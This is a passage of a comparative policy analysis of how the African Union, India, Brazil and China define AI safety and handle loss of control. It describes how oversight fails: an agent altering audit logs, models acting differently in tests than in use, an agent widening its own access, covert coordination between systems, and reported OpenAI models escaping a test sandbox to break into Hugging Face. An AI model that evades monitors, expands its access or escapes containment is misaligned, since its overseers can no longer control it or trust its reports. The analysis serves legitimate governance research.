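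One passage in the discussion paper could have connected the AU's concerns to frontier risk. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the officials wrote that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem" because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. On this view, a ministry that audits models for bias is already looking for one kind of unintended behaviour and could extend the audit to others. The AU wrote a great deal about bias but did not connect it to frontier risk.

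### What changed between May and July 2024

The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) already contains the cybersecurity definition, which stayed the same in the adopted version although other passages changed.

The draft had an annex, missing from the adopted text, that distinguished narrow AI, built for a specific task, from "strong" AI, which could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks and did not yet exist. The AU had once been much keener on very capable AI and saw it as a promise. Turobov quotes early statements in which the AU called AI "the last invention of humanity" and said artificial general intelligence would integrate every industry. The AU dropped the idea as its policy became more practical.

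The draft also proposed an African Alliance on AI, a political bloc that would lead the continent in debates and decisions on AI governance and existential risk. The final version gives that role to the AU Commission and drops the reference to decisions, but keeps the words "existential risks". There is no sign of a dispute like the one European experts had over their paragraph on long-term concerns, perhaps because a single mention in a list of diplomatic topics creates no commitments.

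The deletion of a recommendation on surveillance may matter more in the short run. The draft recommended effective regulation of AI surveillance tools, particularly those that hamper people who defend the rights of others. The final recommendations omit this item and add one on children's safety online, although illegal surveillance is still on the list of threats. AU documents had warned about the surveillance of journalists, as Turobov shows, so the problem was well known. The rule would have restrained the governments whose ministers adopted the text, which may or may not be why it was removed. A focus on present harms cannot explain everything missing from the safety section, since a safeguard against a present harm was also removed.

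### The openings and the follow-up

The final text also adds a Call for Action, in which the African Union asks member states for regulatory frameworks on the safety and security of "advanced and complex AI Systems". This is the closest the strategy comes to a duty specific to frontier AI. The AU does not define "advanced and complex", so a government could apply the phrase to frontier models. But if "safety" keeps its meaning from section 2.4.4.2, the framework would require developers to keep hackers out without limiting what their models can do.

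Concerns about frontier risk fit more easily into the strategy's plans for research. The AU wants African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, funded through grants, fellowships and research chairs. A professor holding one of those chairs could study loss of control over AI.

The AU also plans a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, the closest thing in the strategy to the African AI safety institute that some advocates want. Its remit is to analyse risks in the digital space, to political systems and democratic institutions, and to critical infrastructure. These are the same three British headings, and they easily cover AI-driven cyberattacks but not help with biological weapons, so an omission from a list of examples has become a gap in the centre's mandate. The annual conference on AI safety and security has a looser brief, "different emerging themes",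 and could discuss any frontier risk, but it could not require anyone to act.

The AU makes its boldest proposal in the chapter on governance rather than the safety section. It recommends an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential impact on African societies. The review would happen before a system is built, earlier than pre-release testing. The AU does not explain what would happen if the board objected, or why a company on another continent would apply. The AU also identifies a lack of powerful computers as one of Africa's main barriers to training large models, so the board might not receive any applications for a long time.

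The AU scheduled an advisory board and the designation of centres of excellence for 2025 and 2026, a midterm review for 2027, and the core projects from 2028. Turobov argued in September 2025 that the near-term targets were the strategy's decisive test. It is reasonable to doubt that the AU will meet them when, by its count, about 590 million Africans have no electricity.

*African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the AU wanted countries to include AI-driven threats and online gender-based violence in their plans on women, peace and security. A few days later, AU and EU security officials met in Addis Ababa with AI governance as one of four priorities, alongside terrorism and maritime security (allAfrica, 2026). Both initiatives follow the wider half of the safety section, which covers violence and war. Neither shows whether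 the centre, the conference, the research programme or the frameworks for advanced systems are in place. The 2027 review is the AU's chance to report on them.

### The four questions

The strategy would be a plain case of absorption if judged only by its definition of safety, but the answers to the four questions are more mixed across the whole text.

*Does it name harm that comes from a model's own capabilities or behaviour?* It does in part, since it names bias, stereotypes and false predictions of conflict, which are all examples of AI doing something badly. The strategy touches on danger that grows as models improve when it says that language models are advancing rapidly and creating new safety challenges, but the examples that follow are mostly of people misusing them. It also mentions existential risks but doesn't describe any signs of them that an official could look for.

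The strategy allows action before anyone has observed harm. The African Union wants continuous assessment of risks, impact assessments before systems reach women and vulnerable groups, and validation of AI tools before schools use them. Turobov finds the same approach throughout AU policy, which treats missing infrastructure as a reason to plan early. Because the AU already accepts the case for precaution, advocates of frontier safety would only have to persuade it to extend that precaution to the risks they worry about.

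The African Union strategy takes scale into account in its plan for an ethics board, which would review only large systems with significant effects. It also favours risk-based regulation but sets no thresholds. It does not treat irreversibility as grounds for stricter duties. Its definition of safety assumes that someone can resolve and isolate a breach, which is not possible when a model's weights have been stolen or published.

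The AU strategy is voluntary, and it would place duties on the developer before release only through its proposed ethics board. The AU's first step is to enforce and amend existing laws, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and consumer rights. Its next step is to fill gaps in areas such as gig work, medical devices and public procurement. Procurement offers the most leverage over a distant developer, because a ministry can refuse to buy a model that nobody has tested for dangerous capabilities.

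## India: loss of control turned into human oversight and existing law

The African Union mentioned existential risk once, in a list of diplomatic topics. India's official AI guidelines cover loss of control in much more detail, with a risk category, a passage on remedies, and a recommendation. They are therefore a better test of what happens to a frontier-risk term after drafters include it.

In 2021 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published two papers on "Responsible AI", one setting out seven principles and the other about putting them into practice. One of the principles was "safety and reliability", and others covered equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that pays for computing power, data, training and Indian-built models, later made "Safe and Trusted AI" one of its seven pillars. It has funded work on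 machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and tools that reduce bias, protect privacy and explain a model's output.

Nearly all of this concerns safety in its ordinary meanings. Machine unlearning could also be used for safety in the frontier sense, because a developer can use it to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model, as well as a patient's records. But the official guidelines list it with privacy tools and automated bias detection.

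The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released those guidelines, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the drafting committee, which worked from an earlier draft and more than 2,500 public submissions. The guidelines are voluntary. Their seven "sutras", or principles, come from a report on AI in finance written for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

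In its introduction, the committee notes that some experts expect AI to outperform people at scientific research within a decade, and asks what that would mean for governance. It cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, but does not mention that more than a third of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or higher.

### Following the term through the text

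Near the front, the guidelines summarise India's approach in ten points, one of which lists five risks of AI: malicious use, algorithmic discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. Section 2.4, sixteen pages later, repeats the list and adds a sixth risk, "loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety".

The committee may have meant the shorter list only as examples, but it was easy to take as complete. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists the same five categories and then recommends circuit breakers and audit trails, so it gives readers the remedies for loss of control without mentioning the risk.

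"Systemic risks" has yet another meaning in these lists: disruption to the AI supply chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation.

A later passage in section 2.4 covers loss of control. The committee says that AI systems "can evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict", and that this creates the risk of losing control. This is a weaker idea than the one in frontier-safety arguments, because a system can be hard to predict and still be under control. A weather model is hard to predict, for example, but its operators can switch it off at any time. If the only problem is that outputs are sometimes surprising, having someone check them is enough, and this is roughly what the committee recommends.

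It recommends placing people at "critical decision points" to review and override a system's output before it does harm. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. For critical sectors, it adds regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols. The endnotes cite a report by the research organisation RAND on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies, evidently for this passage. But the passage contains no emergency plan and does not specify who would take charge if a system escaped control, or whom they would call.

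The recommendation at the end of section 2.4 is stronger than the passage. It is to "require" human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure, while the committee's other recommendations there begin with verbs such as "develop", "encourage" and "guide".

The term does not appear after that, either in the action plan or in the practical guidelines for industry. Under the guidelines, companies should obey the law, handle complaints, publish transparency reports and adopt voluntary measures. The guidelines do not mention human oversight, so a company could follow them fully and still omit the one safeguard that the committee wanted made mandatory.

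Official accounts of the guidelines have varied. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, described them to the upper house of parliament on 19 December 2025. According to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he listed the risks of bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency, which fit the everyday meaning of safe AI. He did not mention loss of control, but he also left out malicious use and national security, so he was not avoiding loss of control in particular.

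Loss of control reappeared two months later in Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary for the AI summit in New Delhi. The summary includes it among the risks and refers to "mandating" human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. The government had not abandoned the idea, but whether it is mentioned depends on who writes the summary, as one would expect when no rule or institution relies on the category.

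### What the remedies would catch

Stock market circuit breakers show both the strength and the limits of this approach. Indian exchanges halt trading when a main index moves by 10%, 15% or 20%. This works because prices are easy to measure, every trade passes through an exchange that can halt it, and a pause does little damage. With an AI agent, there may be no single number to monitor, and a pause may do more damage. If the agent has gained access to other companies' computers, its owner has no switch for stopping it there.

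| Failure | Remedy most likely to catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A trading program repeats a mistake thousands of times a second | Circuit breaker | The movement stays just below the threshold |
| Software wrongly recommends ending a family's benefits | Human review | The official has hundreds of cases and approves them all |
| An agent exceeds its instructions on its owner's servers | Audit trail, after the event | The agent can alter the logs |
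| A model behaves well in tests and differently in use | Monitoring during use | Nobody knows what to watch for |
| Two systems coordinate through ordinary-looking messages | Possibly none | The reviewer and the log both show innocent text |
| Someone runs a stolen copy without the safeguards | None | Every remedy depends on the legitimate operator |

The fourth row matters most for frontier models, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now also exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose an electricity company follows the committee's advice. It tests an agent for a month, sees nothing wrong, and requires an engineer's approval before the agent can shut down a substation. Once in service, the agent gives itself wider access to the company's scheduling software. Nobody had marked this as a critical decision, so no engineer has to approve it. Human review covers only the decisions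 that somebody thought of in advance, and the test gave the company false confidence that it had identified the ones that needed review.

These remedies are still useful. Most failures of AI systems are crude, and a log or even an overworked official will catch many of them. The remedies also give frontier developers extra layers of defence. But they are not a complete answer to loss of control, whose worst cases involve a system that evades checks.

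The committee comes closest to a frontier-safety argument earlier, in section 2.3, where it discusses what future systems might do. It warns that advanced AI systems "may create covert protocols" or work together in ways that amplify security problems, spread disinformation and cause "disruptive loss of control". This danger arises from the systems' capabilities and their own behaviour.

But the remedies here are again monitoring standards, audit trails and people at critical decision points. The committee promises more detail in the passage on loss of control, but that passage does not mention coordination between systems. An audit trail helps only if the person reading it can tell what the messages mean, and a covert protocol is designed to prevent that. Each system might also stay within its own limits while the combination did something nobody had approved. A safeguard against such coordination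 would have to monitor the traffic between systems or restrict which systems may communicate.

### A statute for each harm

The committee turns loss of control into human oversight, and it also assigns AI harms to existing laws. It matches a harm to a statute with a similar offence and leaves enforcement to the regulator that already administers that statute. If this works for enough harms, no new AI law is needed, which is the committee's conclusion "at this stage".

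Annexure 4 pairs harms with existing laws. A deepfake used for impersonation falls under the criminal code and the Information Technology Act of 2000. Training a model on personal data without consent falls under the data protection law of 2023, and the Consumer Protection Act covers misleading advertisements for an AI service. Discrimination by recruitment software falls under four laws, including those that protect disabled people, transgender people and members of disadvantaged castes. The remaining rows cover sexual images of children, copyright and the manipulation of securities markets.

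Applying existing law is sensible for these harms. Impersonation is a crime whatever software the impersonator uses, and police already know the law. A deepfake victim gains nothing by waiting years for parliament to pass a special statute.

The committee's table has no row for loss of control, covert coordination, or a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon. It also has none for AI-assisted attacks on power stations, though the committee names cyberattacks on infrastructure as a national security risk. Even a wrong diagnosis by medical software, an ordinary safety problem, is missing. The committee calls the table illustrative, so a missing row does not prove that no law applies. For example, India has had a statute on weapons of mass destruction since 2005. But it targets people who make or traffic in such weapons, and a developer could comply with it without testing what information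 a model can provide about them.

Loss of control would be hard to add to the table because each row covers a wrong that some person or company has committed, usually with a victim who can complain. If an AI system slips out of its operator's control, it may be unclear who committed an offence, and there is no victim to complain until the system does damage. Preventing the escape requires a duty that falls on someone before then, and a table of offences is unlikely to contain one.

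The existing rules that come closest to covering loss of control are cybersecurity rules, listed in another annex. Since 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Unlike the guidelines, these rules are binding, and the committee states that they cover AI systems built into cloud services or critical infrastructure. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the incident whether or not anyone had told the agent to break in.

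The government turned to the same rules in September 2026. Journalists asked IT ministry sources whether India would tighten incident reporting after several cases of AI agents acting beyond their tasks. Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) reports their reply that a duty to report such incidents already existed and that the government was tightening the norms for cybersecurity incidents involving AI. In practice, India therefore treats an agent that acts beyond its instructions as a cybersecurity matter, as the African Union did with AI safety as a whole. The reporting duty is useful, but it applies only once somebody notices a breach.

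One example in the guidelines is more promising. The committee wants a review of the law against sex selection, because AI models that analyse scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. This concern is about what the software can do, so it does not depend on evidence that anyone has used it this way. The law already treats hardware similarly, by allowing manufacturers to sell ultrasound machines only to registered clinics. Indian legislators have therefore accepted, for one serious harm, that a dual-use machine can need controls before anyone misuses it.

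### The words the glossary leaves out

The guidelines end with a glossary of 28 terms. It includes bias, model bias, fairness and equity, but not loss of control. It also has no entry for safety or trustworthiness, although it describes the AI Safety Institute's purpose as promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

The committee does define "human in the loop", as involving human expertise during training and deployment "to actively improve system performance & reliability". The definition does not mention control, even though keeping a human in the loop is the main remedy for loss of control. A radiologist who corrects a model's labels would satisfy the definition.

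The seventh sutra, "Safety, Resilience and Sustainability", comes closest to defining safety. It calls for safeguards that minimise harm, systems that detect anomalies and give early warning, and care for the environment, including a preference for smaller "lightweight" models. The "People First" sutra does not use the word safety, but it is more helpful to frontier-safety arguments. The committee writes there that humans should "as far as possible, have final control over AI systems", and advocates of stricter rules on loss of control could build on that sentence.

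The committee's last annex lists the international standards that India has adopted, including TR 24028, which defines trustworthiness in terms of stakeholders' expectations.

### Why the drafters wanted evidence first

The committee wants India to build its own system for classifying risks, based on "empirical evidence of harm" from a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report incidents without fear of penalties, and officials would look for patterns and decide where rules are needed. Until then the committee relies on voluntary measures, some of which could later become binding.

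The committee's reasons are partly economic. It expects AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and sees voice-based and multilingual services as a way to reach people whom earlier technology did not. One of the sutras is "Innovation over Restraint", and the committee says regulators should avoid requiring approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". It also acknowledges that regulators have limited capacity and that no single agency is in charge of new technology. At the launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, summed up the spirit of the framework as "Do No Harm" and spoke of sandboxes where companies could experiment, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

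One can also argue for using local evidence without appealing to economic growth. Risk lists written in Brussels or San Francisco would probably not have included foetal sex selection, and they give little attention to caste. The committee notes that deepfakes already harm Indian women. An official with a small budget can reasonably start with people who have already been hurt. A licensing requirement would also mainly burden Indian start-ups, because the government has more power over them than over the foreign companies with the most capable models.

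Any rule that waits for evidence has difficulty with harms that have not happened yet, because a database of past incidents will contain no examples of them. India's version has a further problem, which comes from finance. The committee notes the Reserve Bank report's advice to take a "tolerant" view of first-time or one-off failures, while stressing that enforcement should focus on preventing harm. Tolerance makes sense when a bank's loan software misfires once, because the bank can compensate the customer and fix the software, but not when a first failure could cause harm that cannot be undone.

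It is also unclear how voluntary guidelines could restrict deployment, as the government says they do. Prasada told parliament that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". In the same answer, he said that they create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies, and rely on existing law. If existing law has no rule on a particular risk, nothing in the guidelines would stop the deployment of a system that poses it.

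### The AI Safety Institute

The committee gives the AI Safety Institute ten functions, including analysing emerging risks, drafting standards and tests, advising companies on voluntary measures, training officials and representing India in the international network of such institutes. The institute should also "test and evaluate AI systems for risks", which is broad enough to cover a frontier model.

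The details focus more on domestic concerns. The "AI safety tools" it should promote are for bias mitigation, fairness testing and explainability, and its forecasting research is meant to cover online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition. A researcher there could propose studying loss of control as an emerging risk, but would have to argue for including it because, unlike bias, it isn't listed.

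Official statements conflict on whether the institute exists. In a foreword to the guidelines, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, wrote that the IndiaAI Mission "has instituted" it, and the committee called it "recently established". The official summary of February 2026 listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said more projects would follow the institute's formal constitution. The institute most likely began as a network of funded research projects and took legal form later, or had not yet done so.

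By then, the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had 13 such projects. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A week earlier, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

Shrivastava said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. His own examples came from frontier AI: Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, and attacks by OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tools for bias and explainability would not have stopped either. He also wanted India to have a say in international safety rules instead of leaving them to the United States and China. India would have more to contribute if it had a working institute that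 could test frontier models.

### The four questions applied to the guidelines

India's guidelines do better than the African Union's strategy on the first question, about harm from a model's own capabilities or behaviour. The committee names loss of control and the possibility that advanced systems might coordinate covertly. It says less about dangerous knowledge. Its examples of malicious use are deepfakes, data poisoning and attacks on AI systems, and help with biological or chemical weapons is not among them. In the introduction it compares AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology, but only to say that a technology can be used for good or ill.

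The guidelines partly discourage and partly support action before harm occurs. Under the risk framework, action waits for evidence, and the committee tells regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". But the same sentence continues with "or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", and a threat can exist before anyone is hurt. The committee also wants horizon-scanning, simulation exercises, and an expert committee that briefs the government on new AI capabilities. If those experts reported a dangerous capability, a regulator could act on it within the guidelines.

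The guidelines give little attention to scale and irreversibility, and they do not treat permanent harm as a reason for stricter rules. The committee says duties should be proportionate to risk, but it measures risk mostly by sector, so health and finance need more safeguards than other fields. A general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector. It could be classed as low-risk when used as a writing assistant and still be able to do something that no regulator of writing assistants had considered.

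Developers have no duty before release. The committee prefers to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, which shifts responsibility towards deployers. The IndiaAI Mission was supporting four start-ups building foundation models, partly through equity. The government could make a safety test a condition of this funding without passing a law, an option the committee hardly discusses. The condition would not reach foreign developers.

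### The minister's foreword and the promised law

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, gave a different account of AI safety in his February 2026 foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. The foreword mentions model evaluations, dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments as ways to reduce high-impact failures. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Capability thresholds and if-then commitments are frontier-safety tools, and neither is in the guidelines his ministry released three months earlier.

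Vaishnaw then writes that AI safety in the Global South "is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". The definition is circular, but its other two terms are informative. "Inclusion" concerns who benefits from AI, and he goes on to ask for fair access to computing power and data. "Institutional readiness" concerns whether a country has people who can test a model or respond to an incident, which frontier-safety advocates also want. He also calls for "responsible openness" of models. That could conflict with frontier safety because nobody can recall published weights, although much depends on how a government interprets "responsible".

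The foreword had little visible influence on policy at first. In September 2026, amid international calls to pause frontier development, IT ministry sources told reporters that the calls were mostly about frontier models, while India was building applications for its own people. This describes Indian industry fairly but gives an incomplete account of the risk, because Indians also use foreign models, and cyberattacks can harm countries other than the one that trained the model.

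On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He said its most important subject would be "safety related to AI use", and the danger he described was deepfakes. He also wanted a "techno-legal solution", in which technology enforces part of the rule, and expected industry to take the main responsibility, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). This reversed the position of the guidelines, released less than a year earlier, that existing statutes were enough.

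On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern about AI and encryption. This delayed the ministry's own rules, although in September its sources had treated frontier models as mainly a matter for other countries.

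## Latin America: one word for safety and security, and laws built on rights

India's drafters worked in English, which has separate words for safety and security. Spanish and Portuguese each use one word for both, *seguridad* and *segurança*. A minister who promises *IA segura* may mean AI that doesn't harm people, AI that is protected from hacking, or both. The other favourite adjective, *confiable* in Spanish and *confiável* in Portuguese, can mean either "reliable" or "trustworthy", so the same word can describe a machine that merely works and an institution that deserves trust.

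Two Brazilian statutes use *segurança* in different senses. In the consumer code of 1990, it means safety. A product is defective under the code if it lacks the *segurança* that people can legitimately expect from it, as a car with bad brakes does. The data protection law of 2018 uses the word to mean security, which involves using technical and administrative measures to protect personal data from unauthorised access, loss or leaks. This second sense is close to the African Union's definition of safe AI.

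Brazil's AI bill would oblige companies to report *graves incidentes de segurança*. Its examples include danger to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure and serious damage to property or the environment, so translating the phrase as "serious security incidents" would lose the safety meaning of *segurança*. Without the examples, a privacy lawyer would think of a data leak, because the data protection law uses *incidente de segurança* for that. Adding them was a simple and fairly effective way for the drafters to deal with the ambiguity.

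UNESCO's translators needed another one, because the principle on safety and security in its Recommendation depends on the difference between the two words.

| Language | Word for unwanted harms | Word for vulnerabilities to attack |
|---|---|---|
| English | safety | security |
| French | sûreté | sécurité |
| Spanish | seguridad | protección |
| Portuguese | segurança | proteção |

All four languages keep the distinction between safety and security, but it is harder to see in Spanish. In UNESCO's heading, "seguridad y protección", *seguridad* means safety, but in *ciberseguridad* it means security. *Protección* also appears in *protección de datos*, so an official who skims the heading could easily take it to mean information security plus data protection. French has two words, but different fields use them differently. Nuclear engineers, like UNESCO, use *sûreté* for safety. In civil aviation,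 *sûreté* means protection against attackers and *sécurité* means safety, so an aviation official could read UNESCO's heading with the two meanings swapped.

Specialists in Spanish-speaking countries have adopted separate terms for safety and security where they needed to distinguish them. Aviation authorities, for example, use *seguridad operacional* for safety and *seguridad de la aviación* for security. AI policy does not yet have a settled pair of terms.

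The African Union publishes its AI strategy in English, French, Arabic and Portuguese, so its translators also had to find words for "AI safety and security". Their choice has limited effect, because the definition under that heading is about cybersecurity whichever noun they use. Having one word for both ideas, as Spanish and Portuguese do, makes it easier to merge them, but the AU merged them even in its English text, where it had two words available.

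### The same ambiguity in Chinese

Chinese is a good test of how much the language itself matters, because *anquan* (安全) also covers both safety and security. The Chinese title of one draft standard uses the word twice, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it once as part of "cybersecurity technology" and once as part of "basic safety requirements". According to CSET, this standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, is mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party objects to, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. In a second draft standard, on training data, which CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the term ranges from people's physical safety to censorship. If a vague word were enough to crowd out frontier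 risk, that should have happened in China.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even create major *anquan* risks that threaten human survival. The essay also uses *anquan* for attacks on water and electricity networks, and for the "national security" that, in Qing Yuan's view, some countries invoke far too often. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

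Chinese also has a separate word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控). 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, used it on the same website in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safeguards for the test but denied them direct internet access. The models broke out of their isolated environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and went there to look for it. Zhong Yan compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers. The commentary adds that even if every sentence people exchange with an AI is *anquan*, what the AI ends up doing might not be. Although *anquan* is ambiguous, here it clearly means safety in the frontier sense.

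Spanish and Portuguese have equally plain phrases for "loss of control", *pérdida de control* and *perda de controle*. At a conference on 11 November 2026, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the AI bill in Brazil's lower house, said that leaders of large AI companies were themselves worried about "o risco de perda de controle" (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). He therefore does not lack the words to put this risk in the bill.

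In China, the ambiguity of "AI safety" may even have helped bring existential risk into policy. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the term's loose definition in policy documents had begun to include existential risk. China Media Project advises caution, and cites a safety pledge signed by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and others as a case where outsiders saw more agreement than there was. The CSET translations support that caution.

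In China, people probably mattered more than the word. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, later joined by well-connected figures such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. China also has companies that train models near the frontier, which Latin America lacks. This single case shows that an ambiguous word isn't enough to keep frontier risk out of policy debate, but the word may still make some difference.

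Qing Yuan also proposes remedies that are milder than the warning. He or she calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

### What Brazil's bill means by safe and reliable

Brazil has the most developed AI bill in the region, and it has long been close to becoming law. The Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and that seven rival bills were archived.

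In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. In November Ribeiro still called regulation the great challenge ahead. The Senate's version is therefore the one to read, though deputies may change it.

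The bill's first article promises *sistemas seguros e confiáveis*, safe (or secure) and reliable (or trustworthy) systems. The bill has no separate test for either adjective, and the closest it comes is a principle that joins reliability and robustness to *segurança da informação*, information security. That principle, a few lines later, narrows the first article's broad promise, much as happens in the African Union's strategy. The incident-reporting clause, by contrast, supports a reading that centres on harm to people.

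According to Brasil de Fato, the bill grades AI systems by their impact on human life and fundamental rights. It would ban systems of "excessive risk". These include social scoring by the state, tools that enable the production of child abuse material, and autonomous weapons, although the bill exempts systems built solely for national defence. It would impose extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help to select students, diagnose patients or run electricity networks.

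Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, points out that the list of banned systems can be extended but not shortened. Regulators who were persuaded that some kind of model was too dangerous to allow could therefore add it to the list, provided they could describe the danger as harm to fundamental rights.

### Systemic risk without a capability test

In late 2024 Gomes, the bill's rapporteur in the Senate, added the term "systemic risk". In *Complementação de Voto*, his report to the committee on AI, he called it a filter for extra obligations on general-purpose AI. The senators defined it as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose or generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights.

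The term refers to high-impact capabilities in EU law, problems in the AI supply chain in India's guidelines, and rights in Brazil. At the level of definition, Brazil's focus on rights matters less than it might seem. Its constitution protects the right to life, and an epidemic that killed a million people would violate that right on any reading. An advocate of frontier-safety duties could therefore use Brazil's definition as written.

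Deciding which models qualify is difficult. Assessors can measure a capability in a model that has no users yet, for instance by testing how much it helps a novice with a pathogen. An impact on rights usually comes from a particular use affecting a particular group of people, so an assessor starts by asking who will use the system and for what. The bill requires developers of general-purpose systems to consider the uses they can reasonably expect. An honest developer might think of writing emails and summarising contracts but never consider pathogens. The senators did not include a threshold for computing power or a list of dangerous capabilities, either of which would have helped the regulator identify the models that qualify.

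Rights are a natural starting point for the people who have worked on the bill. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), which sent deputies a proposed chapter-by-chapter redraft, describes its team as specialists in law, political science, communication, international relations, sociology and political economy. They are well placed to notice a discriminatory benefits system, while someone who tests models would probably have asked for a capability threshold.

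Much of the bill's structure comes from data protection. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, notes that the bill's principles follow those of Brazilian data protection law. The Senate also chose the data protection authority to coordinate the new regulatory system, the SIA. A companion government bill would create that system, as the Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported in May. Two smaller bills each passed a Chamber committee in 2026 while the main bill was pending. One would extend data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. The other, described in TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination.

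Under the AI bill, the consumer code still governs damage to consumers. One clause in that code deserves more attention from people worried about frontier models. It bars suppliers from selling a product or service that they know, or should know, to be highly dangerous to health or safety. The clause is already in force and applies before anyone is hurt, and the words "should know" give companies a reason to test. It was written with products like toxic toys in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it also covers a chatbot that helps a poisoner.

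The Brazilian government budgeted about 23 billion reais for its 2024 to 2028 national AI plan, mostly for business innovation and for infrastructure, including a supercomputer. Regulation and governance get about 103 million, less than half of one percent. Part of that is for a national centre for algorithmic transparency and *IA confiável* ("reliable AI"). *Confiável*, a legal aim in the bill, is now part of an institution's name, and the centre's staff will have to decide what it means. If they took it to include behaving the same way in use as in testing, they would be doing frontier-safety work under the name of reliability.

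### How the bill does on the four questions

Brazil's proposed law is strongest on developers' duties before release, the area where India and the African Union are weakest. Before putting a general-purpose system that carries systemic risk on the market, a company would have to describe the model, document its tests for reasonably foreseeable risks, and record the risks it could not remove. This is a weaker duty than outside evaluation because the company would choose its own tests, but it would be legally binding.

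However, the duty has a large gap before a system reaches the market. Gomes exempted research, testing and development at that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions, to make clear that the law is mainly about use. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and one of them was unreleased. If a laboratory in São Paulo had run that test, its lawyers would have argued that it was not in real-world conditions until the models escaped. Oddly, Gomes rejected two other amendments that would have removed design and development from the bill, saying that covering every phase was part of a delicate balance.

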